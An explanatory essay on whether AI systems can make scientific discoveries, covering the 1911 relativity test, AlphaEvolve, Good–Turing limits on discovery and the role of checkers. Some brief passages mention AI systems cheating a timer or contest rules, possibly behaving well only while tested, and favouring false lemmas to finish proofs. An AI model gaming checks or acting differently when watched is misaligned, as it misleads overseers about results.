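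Collins and Thorne also tested models on the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a game show. In 2023 ChatGPT failed a simplified version, but about a year later models were getting it right. Collins and Thorne attribute this to new text about the puzzle or to manual corrections, not to better reasoning. When they wrote their own version, people and models answered it very differently. They predict that models will soon catch up on this one too, for the same reasons. But a model that had learned to reason better would also catch up. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to test newer models on versions that nobody has yet discussed.

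Even if Collins is right about groups, AI could still come up with new scientific ideas. Collins and Thorne accept that a new insight can come from almost anywhere, including chance and eccentricity, and say that it becomes science once experts have argued over it. On this account, a machine could propose a theory and people could argue about it, as they did with the theory Einstein proposed in 1905 while working in a patent office. But a machine could not establish the theory as science without people, so the account bears more on whether AI can do research autonomously than on whether it can make discoveries.

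### Who asks the questions

In November 2026, after Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed, some researchers replied that AI had still never posed a question as good. The mathematician Olle Häggström reports in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* (2026) that he heard this from a colleague less than a week after the news. He calls it moving the goalposts. He adds that AI could hardly have met the new standard yet, because mathematicians take years to decide that a question is great, and the best models have been able to do independent research-level mathematics for less than a year.

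Häggström's second point is right. Riemann raised the hypothesis in passing in a short paper, and David Hilbert put it on his list of the most important problems in mathematics only 41 years later. The first point is fair when applied to people who used to ask only for a proof, but Demis Hassabis, who heads DeepMind, was asking for more months before the Riemann proof. Heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* reports his view that solving a conjecture is not enough and that AI must produce groundbreaking conjectures of its own. The lack of a famous question posed by AI is weak evidence that AI cannot ask good ones, but there is equally little evidence that it can.

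Waiting forty years may not be necessary. *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) describes a system that looks for open questions in conflicts between papers published up to a certain date, then checks those questions against later publications. If the system's language model was trained on those later publications, it may be reproducing good questions from them. The check also favours questions that people would have asked anyway.

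In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) make this argument more carefully by sorting discoveries in physics into three kinds: new solutions or predictions, new equations or laws, and new principles or mathematical frameworks, such as calculus. They find AI discoveries of the first two kinds but none of the third. They don't think models lack creativity, and they cite AlphaGo's move 37, which overturned what expert Go players believed. They argue that a computer can easily produce new ideas if it can search widely enough, but that it is hard to judge which ones are worth years of work. Great physicists rely on a gut feeling that they rarely write down, so models have little text to learn it from. Training also pulls models towards the consensus of a field, whereas Einstein persisted with relativity for a decade.

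This may be the best version of the claim that text is not enough, because it is specific about what is missing and why. It also suggests a remedy that requires neither a body nor participation in seminars. A model could learn such judgement from the results of its own attempts if those results came back quickly, and Shalyt and colleagues suggest letting models propose principles and test them with algebra software. This would catch self-contradictory theories but would help less in choosing between two that both fit the facts. Djajadikerta notes that Lorentz's theory, which kept the ether, at first explained the known measurements about as well as Einstein's did.

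### The 1911 test

Hassabis proposed a test at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Developers would train a model only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. In May, *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposed a broader test of whether AI systems can rediscover known breakthroughs.

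To test Zahavy's claim, the training text would have to stop before 1907, when Einstein published the equivalence principle. He used the principle in 1911 to calculate how far the Sun should bend starlight, so text covering all the physics of 1911 would already contain the jump. A model trained on it would still have to find the curved geometry and the field equations. That would be a major achievement, but Zahavy already thinks a model could plausibly do it.

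*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a current model to forget the past century does not reliably remove its later knowledge. Several groups have instead trained new models on old text. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained one called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900, hoping that it would arrive at quantum mechanics and relativity. According to 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an account of a feature in the journal Nature, Hla prompted the model with observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. Mostly it failed, producing sentences that sounded like old physics but did not correctly relate the phenomena. Hla also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about the lift. That thought experiment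 already contains much of the conceptual leap, so even a success would not have refuted Zahavy.

The largest such model its makers knew of in April was talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They mention Hassabis's question, but talkie cannot be used to test it because relativity was well known by 1930. They instead tested whether talkie, whose training text predates digital computers, could learn to program from a few examples. It solved only problems that needed a single simple line or a small change to an example. For instance, given a function that moves each letter five places along the alphabet, it wrote the function that moves them back by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Performance improved slowly with model size.

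Later knowledge is difficult to keep out of a model trained on historical text. Levine and colleagues filtered their text for anachronisms, yet talkie still contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. They also used Claude to grade talkie's answers while training it to hold a conversation, which they admit introduced modern habits. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) looks for such leaks by testing models on 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. It measures how improbable a description of each event is under each model and whether the model can recall the event. If a model recalls events from after its cutoff, its training data included later text.

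The more serious problem is that these models are weak. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on old pages transcribed by conventional software learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. A simple clean-up of the text raised this to 70%. They estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. The original ChatGPT could not do original theoretical physics even with the modern internet in its training data. If a model of the same strength failed the 1911 test, that would be almost no evidence about whether models can do abduction. Researchers would first have to show that the model can do the deductive part, for example by giving it the equivalence principle and asking what gravity does to light.

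Shalyt and colleagues suggest avoiding both problems by inventing artificial worlds with hidden laws and asking AI systems to find simple theories of them. The strongest current models could take that test, and the answer could not appear in their training text. But whoever designs the world also chooses what a model can observe in it, a choice that Collins says Kepler had to make for himself.

### How much of science is like this

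None of these critics has shown that machines cannot invent concepts. Zahavy wants to build AI that can make the jump, and Djajadikerta wants AI designed to look for new paradigms. Collins answers "Not yet" when asked whether anyone can build a machine that passes for human, and Collins and Thorne say that unforeseeable developments could overturn their arguments. Shalyt and colleagues see growing evidence that AI creativity has no fundamental limit. If the critics are right about what is missing, their arguments count against systems that learn only from published text. They disagree about what to add to those systems.

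It is also unclear how much research needs such concepts. Collins and Thorne place most scientific activity within normal science, and think that a share of it, perhaps a growing one, becomes hypernormal. But they also say that Kuhn's distinction was always too stark, as Kuhn came to realise, because normal science includes adventurous proposals and sharp disagreements. Concepts also vary in size, so anyone who says that AI cannot invent them has to say how large a concept they mean. In May 2026 an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. The computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan, whom 张 quotes, called this real conceptual progress because the system had introduced some small new abstractions, although it was still combining ideas from the mathematical literature.

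AI may also be changing which problems scientists study. Djajadikerta cites a study of 41 million papers which found that scientists who use AI publish more and receive more citations, but that AI-assisted research as a whole covers a range of topics about 5% narrower. Djajadikerta thinks this narrowing occurs because AI draws people to problems with plenty of data, which existing paradigms usually handle best. The study can't show what AI would be able to study, because it only covers what people chose to study with it. But it does suggest that researchers in a field could become very productive while getting worse at noticing when they need a new idea.

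Large conceptual inventions would look like a tiny part of science if we measured it by hours worked. Einstein needed eight years and a few collaborators to get from the equivalence principle to the field equations of general relativity, and thousands of physicists have worked within the theory since.

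## The view that discovery is recombination and search

*Scientific Creativity*, a paper on the psychology of science, proposes a general theory that scientists make discoveries by recombination, which means joining separate existing ideas to make something new. In support, it quotes Einstein, whose work supplies the critics' favourite example, as saying that "combinatorial play" was the essential feature of productive thought. If the theory is right, an AI system could make discoveries using ideas from its training data, provided it had a large stock of them, a way to combine them, and a way to tell which results are good.

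### What influential papers are made of

Some of the evidence is historical. *Scientific Creativity* cites an analysis of 100 breakthrough discoveries and 100 inventions that found all of them were combinations, and the paper also counts special relativity as one. But such an analysis starts from finished ideas, and anyone who looks for parts in a finished idea will probably find some.

Citation records allow a less subjective test. Researchers treat the journals that a paper cites as its parts. A paper that cites 20 journals contains 190 pairs of journals, and some of those pairs turn up together in thousands of other papers while others hardly ever do. *SciSciNet* scored papers from 1950 to 2000 in this way and counted the "hits", meaning papers in the top 5% of their field and year by citations after ten years. The hit rates were:

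| Typical pairs in the paper | With highly unusual pairs | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| More conventional | 7.32% | 4.18% |
| Less conventional | 6.48% | 3.55% |

Papers with highly unusual pairs became hits about 1.8 times as often as papers without them. A conventional background also helped, but less. *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact* (Shi and Evans, 2023) found a similar pattern in tens of millions of papers and patents, and linked the surprising combinations to outsiders from distant disciplines. This is encouraging for AI because a language model has learned from text from nearly every discipline.

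These studies can't show that all discovery is recombination, because they assume it. *Is novel research worth doing?*, which uses the same kind of measure, defines innovation as recombining pieces of existing knowledge. A paper that introduced a wholly new concept would get a score based on the journals it cited. Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity cited no publications, so it has no pairs of journals to score. The studies do show that unusual combinations of existing work are a good source of influential science.

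### Sutton's three steps

Ten thousand ideas make about 50 million pairs and 170 billion sets of three, and nearly all are useless, so the theory must also explain how anyone finds the good ones. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, has an explanation that applies to both people and machines. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports that he divides discovery into variation, evaluation and selective retention. A system produces different options, tests them, and keeps what works. He finds the same steps in evolution and in the scientific method.

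Reinforcement learning combines variation, evaluation and retention. A program learning the board game Go varies its moves, evaluates them by the result of each game, and retains the ones from games it won.

Learning from text alone does not include the evaluation step. If a model gives some probability to a better idea than the one an author wrote down, training lowers that probability, just as it would for a worse idea. The trained model can still produce plenty of variety, because it picks its words partly at random, but without a test, nothing favors a good new idea over a bad one. Sutton compares the output to the research paper in an old joke, which has good parts and new parts but none that are both.

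Sutton says that some AI systems are already capable of discovery, although his complaint is often quoted as a case against it. His examples include AlphaGo, the mathematical system AlphaProof, the programming tool Claude Code and AlphaFold, though AlphaFold fits less well because it learned mainly from protein structures that people had already worked out. He objects to models that do not evaluate their own output while they run. Like LeCun's complaint about pure language models, this objection applies to few of the systems that researchers rely on in 2026.

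Sutton does think that today's systems lack continual learning. Their networks learn in one long phase and tend to lose the ability to learn as training goes on. He wants systems that keep generating variations, evaluating them and retaining the good ones for as long as they operate.

### How AlphaEvolve searches

Google DeepMind built the three steps into FunSearch, the 2023 system that came up in the exchange between Wyeth and Demski, and then into a more powerful successor. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the successor's loop:

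1. A user supplies a starting program, which can be very crude, and an evaluator, which is code that gives any candidate program a score.
2. AlphaEvolve takes one earlier program from its database to improve, adds a few others as inspiration, and puts them all into a prompt with their scores.
3. A language model proposes changes to the code.
4. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it.
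5. The program goes into the database, and the loop starts again.

The database keeps a variety of programs as well as the highest scorers, so that the search doesn't commit too early to one approach.

The best-known result is a method for multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The school method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method for 2 × 2 matrices that takes 7 instead of 8, and applying it twice multiplies 4 × 4 matrices in 7 × 7 = 49. Nobody had improved on 49 for ordinary numbers with a method that also extends to larger matrices. AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48, using complex numbers. The saving grows with size, because large matrices can be split repeatedly into 4 × 4 blocks. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, five rounds of splitting give 48⁵ multiplications instead of 49⁵, about 10% fewer.

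AlphaEvolve found the new method by improving a standard program that searches for such methods by making many small numerical adjustments. It improved the program through 15 successive changes, which added random noise, a penalty that pushed the numbers towards whole and half values, and a limit that rose and fell during the search. Most of these are standard tricks in machine learning. With them, the program found a method that mathematicians had failed to find for 56 years, which makes this a clear case of discovery by recombination.

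The language model contributes more than random variation. FunSearch needed millions of samples from a small model and gained nothing from a larger one. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples, and Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve does better with better models. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) compares a cheap model with an expensive one. On an easy problem, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls but still beat the published record for a few dollars. On a harder problem, it never reached the most elaborate constructions. Using only expensive models sometimes did worse than mixing in a cheap one, possibly because the cheap model's odd suggestions added variety.

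Georgiev and colleagues, who include the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best known answer on most and beat it on several. They conclude that it excels at getting results that were already within reach of current mathematics, but for which nobody had spent the time to find "the right combination of standard ideas". They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insights. They based this judgement on their experience with a system that used 2025 models.

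One experiment by Georgiev and colleagues suggests that a search can stall even when the system has the ideas it needs. They asked AlphaEvolve for the smallest possible set of a certain kind in a q × q grid of points with its own finite arithmetic. At first it found sets that left out roughly q log q points. They then told it that a set could leave out about q^(3/2) points, which is far more when q is large, but not how to build one. AlphaEvolve immediately began to find sets of that kind and eventually matched the figure. The model must therefore have been able to assemble a method before it received the hint.

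However, not all progress in such searches comes from recombination. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examined 121 runs of four similar systems on 16 tasks in mathematics and programming. The most common kind of edit only changed numerical settings. Edits that restructured the program were rarer but more likely to raise the score. About 30% of the lines added in a typical run were exact copies of lines deleted earlier. Pelleriti and colleagues also took programs from the middle of runs and tuned their settings with a conventional method, allowing 24 trials for each. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program scored at least as well as the best program from the whole run.

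The last result means that much of the later progress on those mathematical tasks was tuning that needs no language model, though the language model had written the programs that the conventional method tuned. The four systems did not include AlphaEvolve, and each run had only 100 rounds. Still, a new record from such a system may reflect a new idea or just better settings, and the score alone does not show which.

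People also do more of the work than the word "autonomous" suggests. Georgiev and colleagues usually set up a problem within a few hours, but they found that AlphaEvolve always did much better with an expert in the problem than with a non-expert. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve's users, describes experts who took many months to work out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. Whoever writes the evaluator decides what counts as progress before the search starts. AlphaEvolve also falls short of what Sutton wants, because its language model learns nothing from the search. The results stay in a database, and each new problem starts with a new one.

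Newer systems do more of the checking themselves. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, November 2026) describes how teams of AI agents improved quantum algorithms for modelling fusion energy, chemistry and enzymes. The agents made some operations up to 290 times more efficient and proved their algorithms correct in Lean, according to Radar Digital's *Google uses AI to optimize quantum algorithms by up to 290 times* (2026).

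### How many false statements a discovery costs

Bad guesses do little harm in AlphaEvolve because its evaluator discards them. A language model working alone has no such filter, and researchers have tried to calculate how many of its new statements would be true. They start from the *missing mass*, the probability that the next item drawn from a source has not been seen before.

Suppose a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only members of their species in the catch. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, puts the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species at 20%. The reasoning is that any of those 20 would have belonged to a new species if the naturalist had caught it last.

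In 2024 Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala applied this estimate to the false statements that language models generate. If 20% of the facts in the training text appear only once, about 20% of the facts in further text from the same source would be new. A calibrated model, whose probabilities match real frequencies, must therefore give about 20% of its probability to statements that are not in its training text. Kalai and Vempala assumed that all such statements are equally likely to be true. Since false statements vastly outnumber true ones, nearly every new statement the model generates would then be false.

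Under that assumption, no learning algorithm could discover anything. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, replace it with one that leaves room for discovery. They divide unseen statements into a small frontier of candidate truths, which the training data make plausible without settling, and a vast remainder that is almost entirely false. Each statement on the frontier has a probability of being true that lies between two limits, α and β. If g is the share of the model's frontier guesses that are true, then

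expected discoveries ÷ expected false frontier statements = g / (1 − g)

When g is 0.5, the ratio is 0.5/0.5, or one discovery for each false statement, and when g is 0.1, it is 0.1/0.9, or one discovery for every nine. The substantive claim is that g cannot exceed β however good the learning algorithm is, because the training data do not contain enough information to determine which candidates are true. A model can improve its ratio by guessing only what is nearly certain, but then its discoveries will be small.

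With a reliable checker, the only loss from a false guess is the time it takes to test it. If g is 0.1 and the guesses are independent, the probability that at least one of 16 is true is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%, and the checker can then find a true one.

Uzunoglu and colleagues also derive limits on how much a model discovers in total. Leaving out corrections for imperfect calibration and limited data, they are

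α(1 − ρ)μ ≤ D ≤ βμ

D is the expected share of discoveries in the model's output, μ is the Good–Turing estimate, and ρ is the share of the model's unseen statements that fall outside the frontier. If μ is 0.2, α is 0.1, β is 0.5 and ρ is 0.5, then between 1% and 10% of the output would be discoveries. Both limits rise with μ. Facts that appear only once in the training data, which Uzunoglu and colleagues call monofacts, should therefore lead to more discoveries and more falsehoods.

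### Testing the theory on materials and DNA

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this prediction by training two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, on data with different shares of monofacts. In the materials task, a model received a set of chemical elements, some desired properties and the positions of the atoms in a crystal, but not which element occupied each position. It had to give the material's exact formula. In one example, the elements were iron, manganese, oxygen, phosphorus and antimony, and the answer was MnFe₃Sb₂(PO₄)₆. The training materials came from the November 2024 version of a database. The test formulas first appeared in the September 2025 version, after both models' knowledge cutoffs.

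A monofact here was a set of elements that occurred only once in the training data. Within 16 guesses, gpt-oss-20b found 21.3% of the test materials when no training examples were monofacts, 22.5% when half were, and 27.8% when all were. The models all trained on the same number of examples.

In the genomics task, a model received a 200-letter stretch of DNA and had to find the single edit that would change its activity by specified amounts in three kinds of human cell. The first stage of training used 20,000 examples and the second used 4,000. A sequence counted as a monofact if no other training example overlapped it by more than 150 letters. Discovery again rose steadily with the share of monofacts in both models, whether they had one guess or 16.

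Further experiments on materials tested other explanations. Monofacts still helped when every training set contained the same number of different element sets, so variety alone does not explain the gain. They stopped helping when the model was trained on the same data three or five times, which also made it less well calibrated, as the theory predicts. More reasoning raised the scores but did not remove the trend. Training on DNA alone did little for materials, so the models had not learned a general ability to make discoveries.

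The main materials result only partly fits the theory. According to the theory, monofacts help by making a model generate more unseen statements. This happened on new materials from the same source as the training data, where discoveries and falsehoods rose together. But on the test materials from 2025, 98% to 99% of the model's output was unseen at every share of monofacts, so that amount could hardly grow. Instead, a larger share of the guesses was correct. Uzunoglu and colleagues attribute this to a shift between the two sources and acknowledge that their upper limit need not hold across such a shift. The experiment is therefore better evidence that rare examples help models make discoveries than that the theory correctly explains why.

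"Discovery" also has a modest meaning here, because every test material was already known and the model was given both its elements and the arrangement of its atoms. When Uzunoglu and colleagues gave the model only the elements, its success rate fell from 27.8% to 13.9%. However, they accepted only the exact formula on record, so a different material with the right properties would have counted as a failure. And 72.3% of the test materials were literally recombinations, with elements that no training example had combined.

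The theory's assumptions limit what we can conclude from it about research. It assumes that each document states one fact, that the training data contain no falsehoods, and that false statements exponentially outnumber true ones. Uzunoglu and colleagues admit that α and β are difficult to estimate, so nobody can yet calculate the limits for a real field of science. Most importantly for this dispute, the theory starts from a fixed, finite list of possible statements. "−2 is a number" would have to be on the list before anyone had thought of negative numbers. The theory therefore covers discoveries that existing concepts can express, but not the invention of new concepts.

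### Whether recombination is real novelty

*Scientific Creativity* holds that special relativity is a combination of existing ideas. If that is right, a critic who accepts everything so far but says that rearranging old ideas does not create a new one must also deny that special relativity, one of the most admired discoveries in physics, was a new idea.

Even negative numbers can be built from familiar parts. A pair of counting numbers such as (1, 3) can stand for "1 take away 3". Two pairs (a, b) and (c, d) stand for the same number whenever a + d = b + c, so (1, 3) is the same as (3, 5) because 1 + 5 = 3 + 3. Adding two pairs means adding their parts. The number 5 can be written as (6, 1), and adding (1, 3) gives (7, 4), which is 3. So (1, 3) behaves as −2 should. The construction uses only counting numbers, pairs and addition, all of which could appear in a text that never mentions negative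 numbers.

This weakens the contrast between recombination and conceptual invention, but it doesn't show that a model would find the combination. Mathematicians worked out this construction in the nineteenth century, long after people had started using negative numbers, and they already knew what they wanted it to do. If every idea is a combination of earlier ones, we learn very little about how hard a discovery was to make by calling it a combination.

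The difficulty of a search depends on how many combinations there are and whether partial progress earns a better score. AlphaEvolve works best when a slightly better program scores slightly higher, so that it can improve programs in small steps. The matrix problem was set up this way. General relativity could not be scored like this, because a half-built replacement for Newton's theory would have fitted the measurements worse than Newton's theory did. Researchers can also wrongly reject a good candidate, as Einstein and Grossmann did when they discarded their nearly correct equations in 1913.

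## The view that checking answers, not novelty, sets the limit

Some researchers think a good checker could do for research in general what the evaluator does for AlphaEvolve. In their view, a model that is usually wrong on new problems can still work alone if a checker catches its errors. Without a way to tell which answers are wrong, even a model that is usually right may need constant supervision. How far people can leave research to AI would depend more on how well someone can check the answers than on how new the problems are.

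People who disagree about much else in AI share this view. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, expects the methods behind the proof of the Riemann hypothesis to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", which he thinks includes making AI better at making AI (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, starts from nearly the same premise but is much less impressed. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) points out that the proof relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of mathematics that people wrote for Lean over several years. Medicine has nothing similar. He says that formal verification is straightforward in mathematics but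 difficult elsewhere, and that it has helped mathematics more than other fields, as he predicted in 2024.

Yudkowsky and Marcus differ mainly over how much else can be tested. Marcus compares the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, a win that led to little outside chess. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while developers can train one language model with any checkers they have. But they need those checkers, and few fields have one as good as Lean. *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science* (Neuroskeptic, 2026), a neuroscientist's blog post, notes that Lean lets a system try anything without the risk of a false proof, while empirical scientists can never be perfectly confident in their data. Software is in between, because tests can pass a faulty program or fail a correct one, as *Large Language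 Monkeys* (2024) warns. Even in mathematics, Lean can confirm that a construction of the negative numbers works, but it can't check whether negative numbers are worth having.

### How good a checker has to be

In May 2026, Marcus complained in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines* that an earlier OpenAI success came with "a numerator but not a denominator", since nobody outside the company knew how many attempts had failed. OpenAI's October release included both numbers, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had produced results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems, or 9.3%.

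Suppose that each attempt at a problem has a 9.3% chance of being right, and that a checker accepts every right answer. Of 1,000 attempts, 93 are right and 907 are wrong. The value of what comes out depends on how many of the 907 the checker lets through:

| Share of wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
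| 0% | 93 | 0 | 100% |
| 1% | 93 | 9 | 91% |
| 10% | 93 | 91 | 51% |
| 100% (no checker) | 93 | 907 | 9% |

In general,

share right = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

where p is the model's success rate, t is the share of right answers that the checker accepts, and f is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The figures are illustrative. The 9.3% is a share of problems, not of attempts, some of the 372 results settle only special cases, and the error rates in the table are invented.

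The formula also shows how novelty still matters. For 99% of accepted answers to be right at a success rate of 9.3%, the checker can accept only about one in 1,000 wrong answers. If the problems are harder and the success rate is 1%, it can accept only about one in 10,000. If the model never produces a right answer, even a perfect checker will have none to accept. The view therefore implies that a low success rate is tolerable but a rate of zero is not, so it doesn't refute those who think models cannot cross conceptual gaps.

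### Why more attempts do not replace a better checker

It might seem that a system could make up for a poor checker by trying more often. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for what this achieves. If a system makes N attempts and submits one of those that the checker accepts, chosen at random, its chance of submitting a right answer is

S = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

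where a is the chance that an attempt is both right and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted at all. As N grows, the second factor approaches 1, so S approaches a/s, which is the share of accepted answers that are right. With the 10% checker from the table, ten attempts give a 44% chance of a right answer and a hundred give 51%, and no number of attempts gives more. With the perfect checker, ten attempts give 62% and a hundred give over 99.9%.

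Even the last figure is too optimistic for real problems, because it holds only if they are all equally hard. Iyengar reports that a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, solved problems from a mathematics set in 27% of attempts on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, it would have solved 96% of them at least once in ten attempts. It actually solved 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

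A model's successes are also least trustworthy on hard problems. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had models write short programs until one passed a set of basic tests, then ran a much more thorough set on the programs that passed. The weaker a model was, the more of its passing programs were wrong, and some models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o however often they tried. They then gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong one that passed. With realistic penalties, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, even if computing was free. If a model needs many attempts at a problem, it is usually bad at that problem, so a program that finally passes is more likely to be wrong. These models are now old, but a related difficulty may get worse as models improve. Iyengar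 found that, on three sets of programming problems, tests accepted a larger share of stronger models' wrong answers than of weaker models'.

When neither Lean nor a test can check an answer, developers often ask other language models to judge it. Adding judges helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems, were each accepted by at least six of eight AI judges. If the judges had erred independently, each would have had to accept about 60% of all wrong answers to produce that result. A majority vote makes matters worse when it increases wrong acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones. This happened on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

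Kucharski, in *Solving maths won’t solve intelligence*, recalls that Voltaire complained about this mistake in French courts, which added up "quarter proofs" and "eighth proofs". Eight pieces of hearsay counted as a full proof, even if all of them were "the echo of a groundless report".

### What happens to the third premise

Premise 3 of the ceiling argument was that nobody can leave work to a system that persistently fails at it. With the perfect checker in the table, the system fails more than nine times in ten, yet every result it delivers is right, so the premise is false as stated. A better version would be that people can't leave work to a system if they can't catch its failures with reasonable effort.

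The time spent checking matters because, at a success rate of 9.3%, someone has to check about eleven attempts for each correct one. If a mathematician needs a week to check a proof, each correct proof takes eleven weeks of a mathematician's time, and the work is hardly autonomous. Lean replaces those weeks with computer time. A person still has to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one intended, but that can be quick. OpenAI's October release includes a 199-page proof of a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis, and Leech and colleagues report that the result's statement in Lean is nine lines long.

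The original premise is also partly right when a project needs one particular result. A laboratory that can use any solved problems can give a model 4,000 and collect a few hundred answers, but an engineer who needs the answer to a specific one has less than a one-in-ten chance of getting it. Trying again will help only if the first failure was bad luck.

Undetected errors do more harm when results build on each other. Suppose ten results each depend on the one before, and an error in any of them ruins the last. If each has a 91% chance of being right, as with the 1% checker, the chance that all ten are right is 39%. With the 10% checker, it is about 0.1%. Research isn't always so fragile, because later work sometimes exposes an earlier mistake. But a search can also favor mistakes. In mathematics, anything follows from a false statement, so a false lemma may be unusually useful to a system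 rewarded for finishing proofs.

AI systems already build on their own results. The October release includes a proof that Hilbert's tenth problem is unsolvable for fractions, meaning that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues note that the proof depends on two other results from the same release. An error in either would undermine it.

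Lean makes much longer chains of reasoning possible. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17 million lines of Lean, and that independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several proof-checking programs. If each line had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an undetected error, the whole proof would have had about a 1 in 24 million chance of being error-free. No field that relies on experiments or human judgement could support an argument of that length. Alignment research may be worse off than most, because a model might behave well only while someone is testing it.

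### Do discoveries speed up where checking is cheap?

If checking answers sets the limit, AI should speed up discovery most in fields where answers are easy to check. METR's comparison of discovery rates, published in August 2026, allows a rough test of this prediction.

Software vulnerabilities fit well. A researcher can often confirm that a flaw is real by running an attack and seeing whether it works. METR counted the flaws disclosed in several widely used products:

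| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Disclosed in 2026, up to the date shown | Share of the 2026 flaws credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (24 June) | 42% |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (5 August) | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | 1.3% |

The rise is sharp everywhere, although AI's part in it is clear only for cURL and OpenSSL. A working attack shows that a flaw exists, but not that it matters much. Of the 15 cURL flaws credited to AI, 12 had the lowest severity rating, compared with 10 of the other 21. Across all software, from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, the number of flaws disclosed grew by 45%, while the number that attackers are known to have used grew by 10%. The gap may narrow, because attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its disclosure.

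METR saw a smaller rise in mathematics. Monthly submissions of new combinatorics papers roughly doubled between January and July, and AI helped solve three problems from well-known lists. METR called this weak evidence of acceleration. The October release and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis have since made the evidence much stronger.

Optimisations do not fit this view. People can check whether a program is faster by running and timing it, yet METR found no clear acceleration in any of its seven series. This puzzled METR because in January a group of researchers had reported improving on the best known results for all five optimisation problems they tried, using a simple model and very little computing.

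One possible explanation is that people have spent far more on finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic alone pledged up to $100 million worth of access to its model Claude Mythos Preview for finding and fixing them. Another is that AI companies keep their best optimisations secret. That could explain slow public progress in training language models, but hardly in chess. The leading chess program, Stockfish, is open source and gains about 50 points of playing strength a year, about the same rate as before.

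The two kinds of series also count different things. Each new flaw in a large program adds one to the total, however minor, whereas a new record has to beat the best previous result. The exponent that describes how fast the work of multiplying large matrices grows with their size fell from 2.81 to 2.38 between 1969 and 1990, but six improvements since 2010 have lowered it by only 0.0024. If records become harder to beat over time, a steady pace of new records may hide a growing contribution from AI.

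Optimisations may also be harder to check than they look. METR's figures for Stockfish come from matches of 20,000 games, but luck can still shift the result by about two points, so a one-point change is hard to distinguish from no change. AI systems may also find ways to cheat a timer. In a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible, an AI system set the latest accepted record. The organisers have not accepted a later, faster AI entry, which may have exploited the rules.

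A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Why was cybersecurity automated before AI R&D* suggests that finding vulnerabilities is a narrower job than AI R&D. In this view, someone who only looked for slow code could be automated in the same way, but a research engineer could not yet be, because part of the engineer's value comes from insights, trade-offs and larger design decisions.

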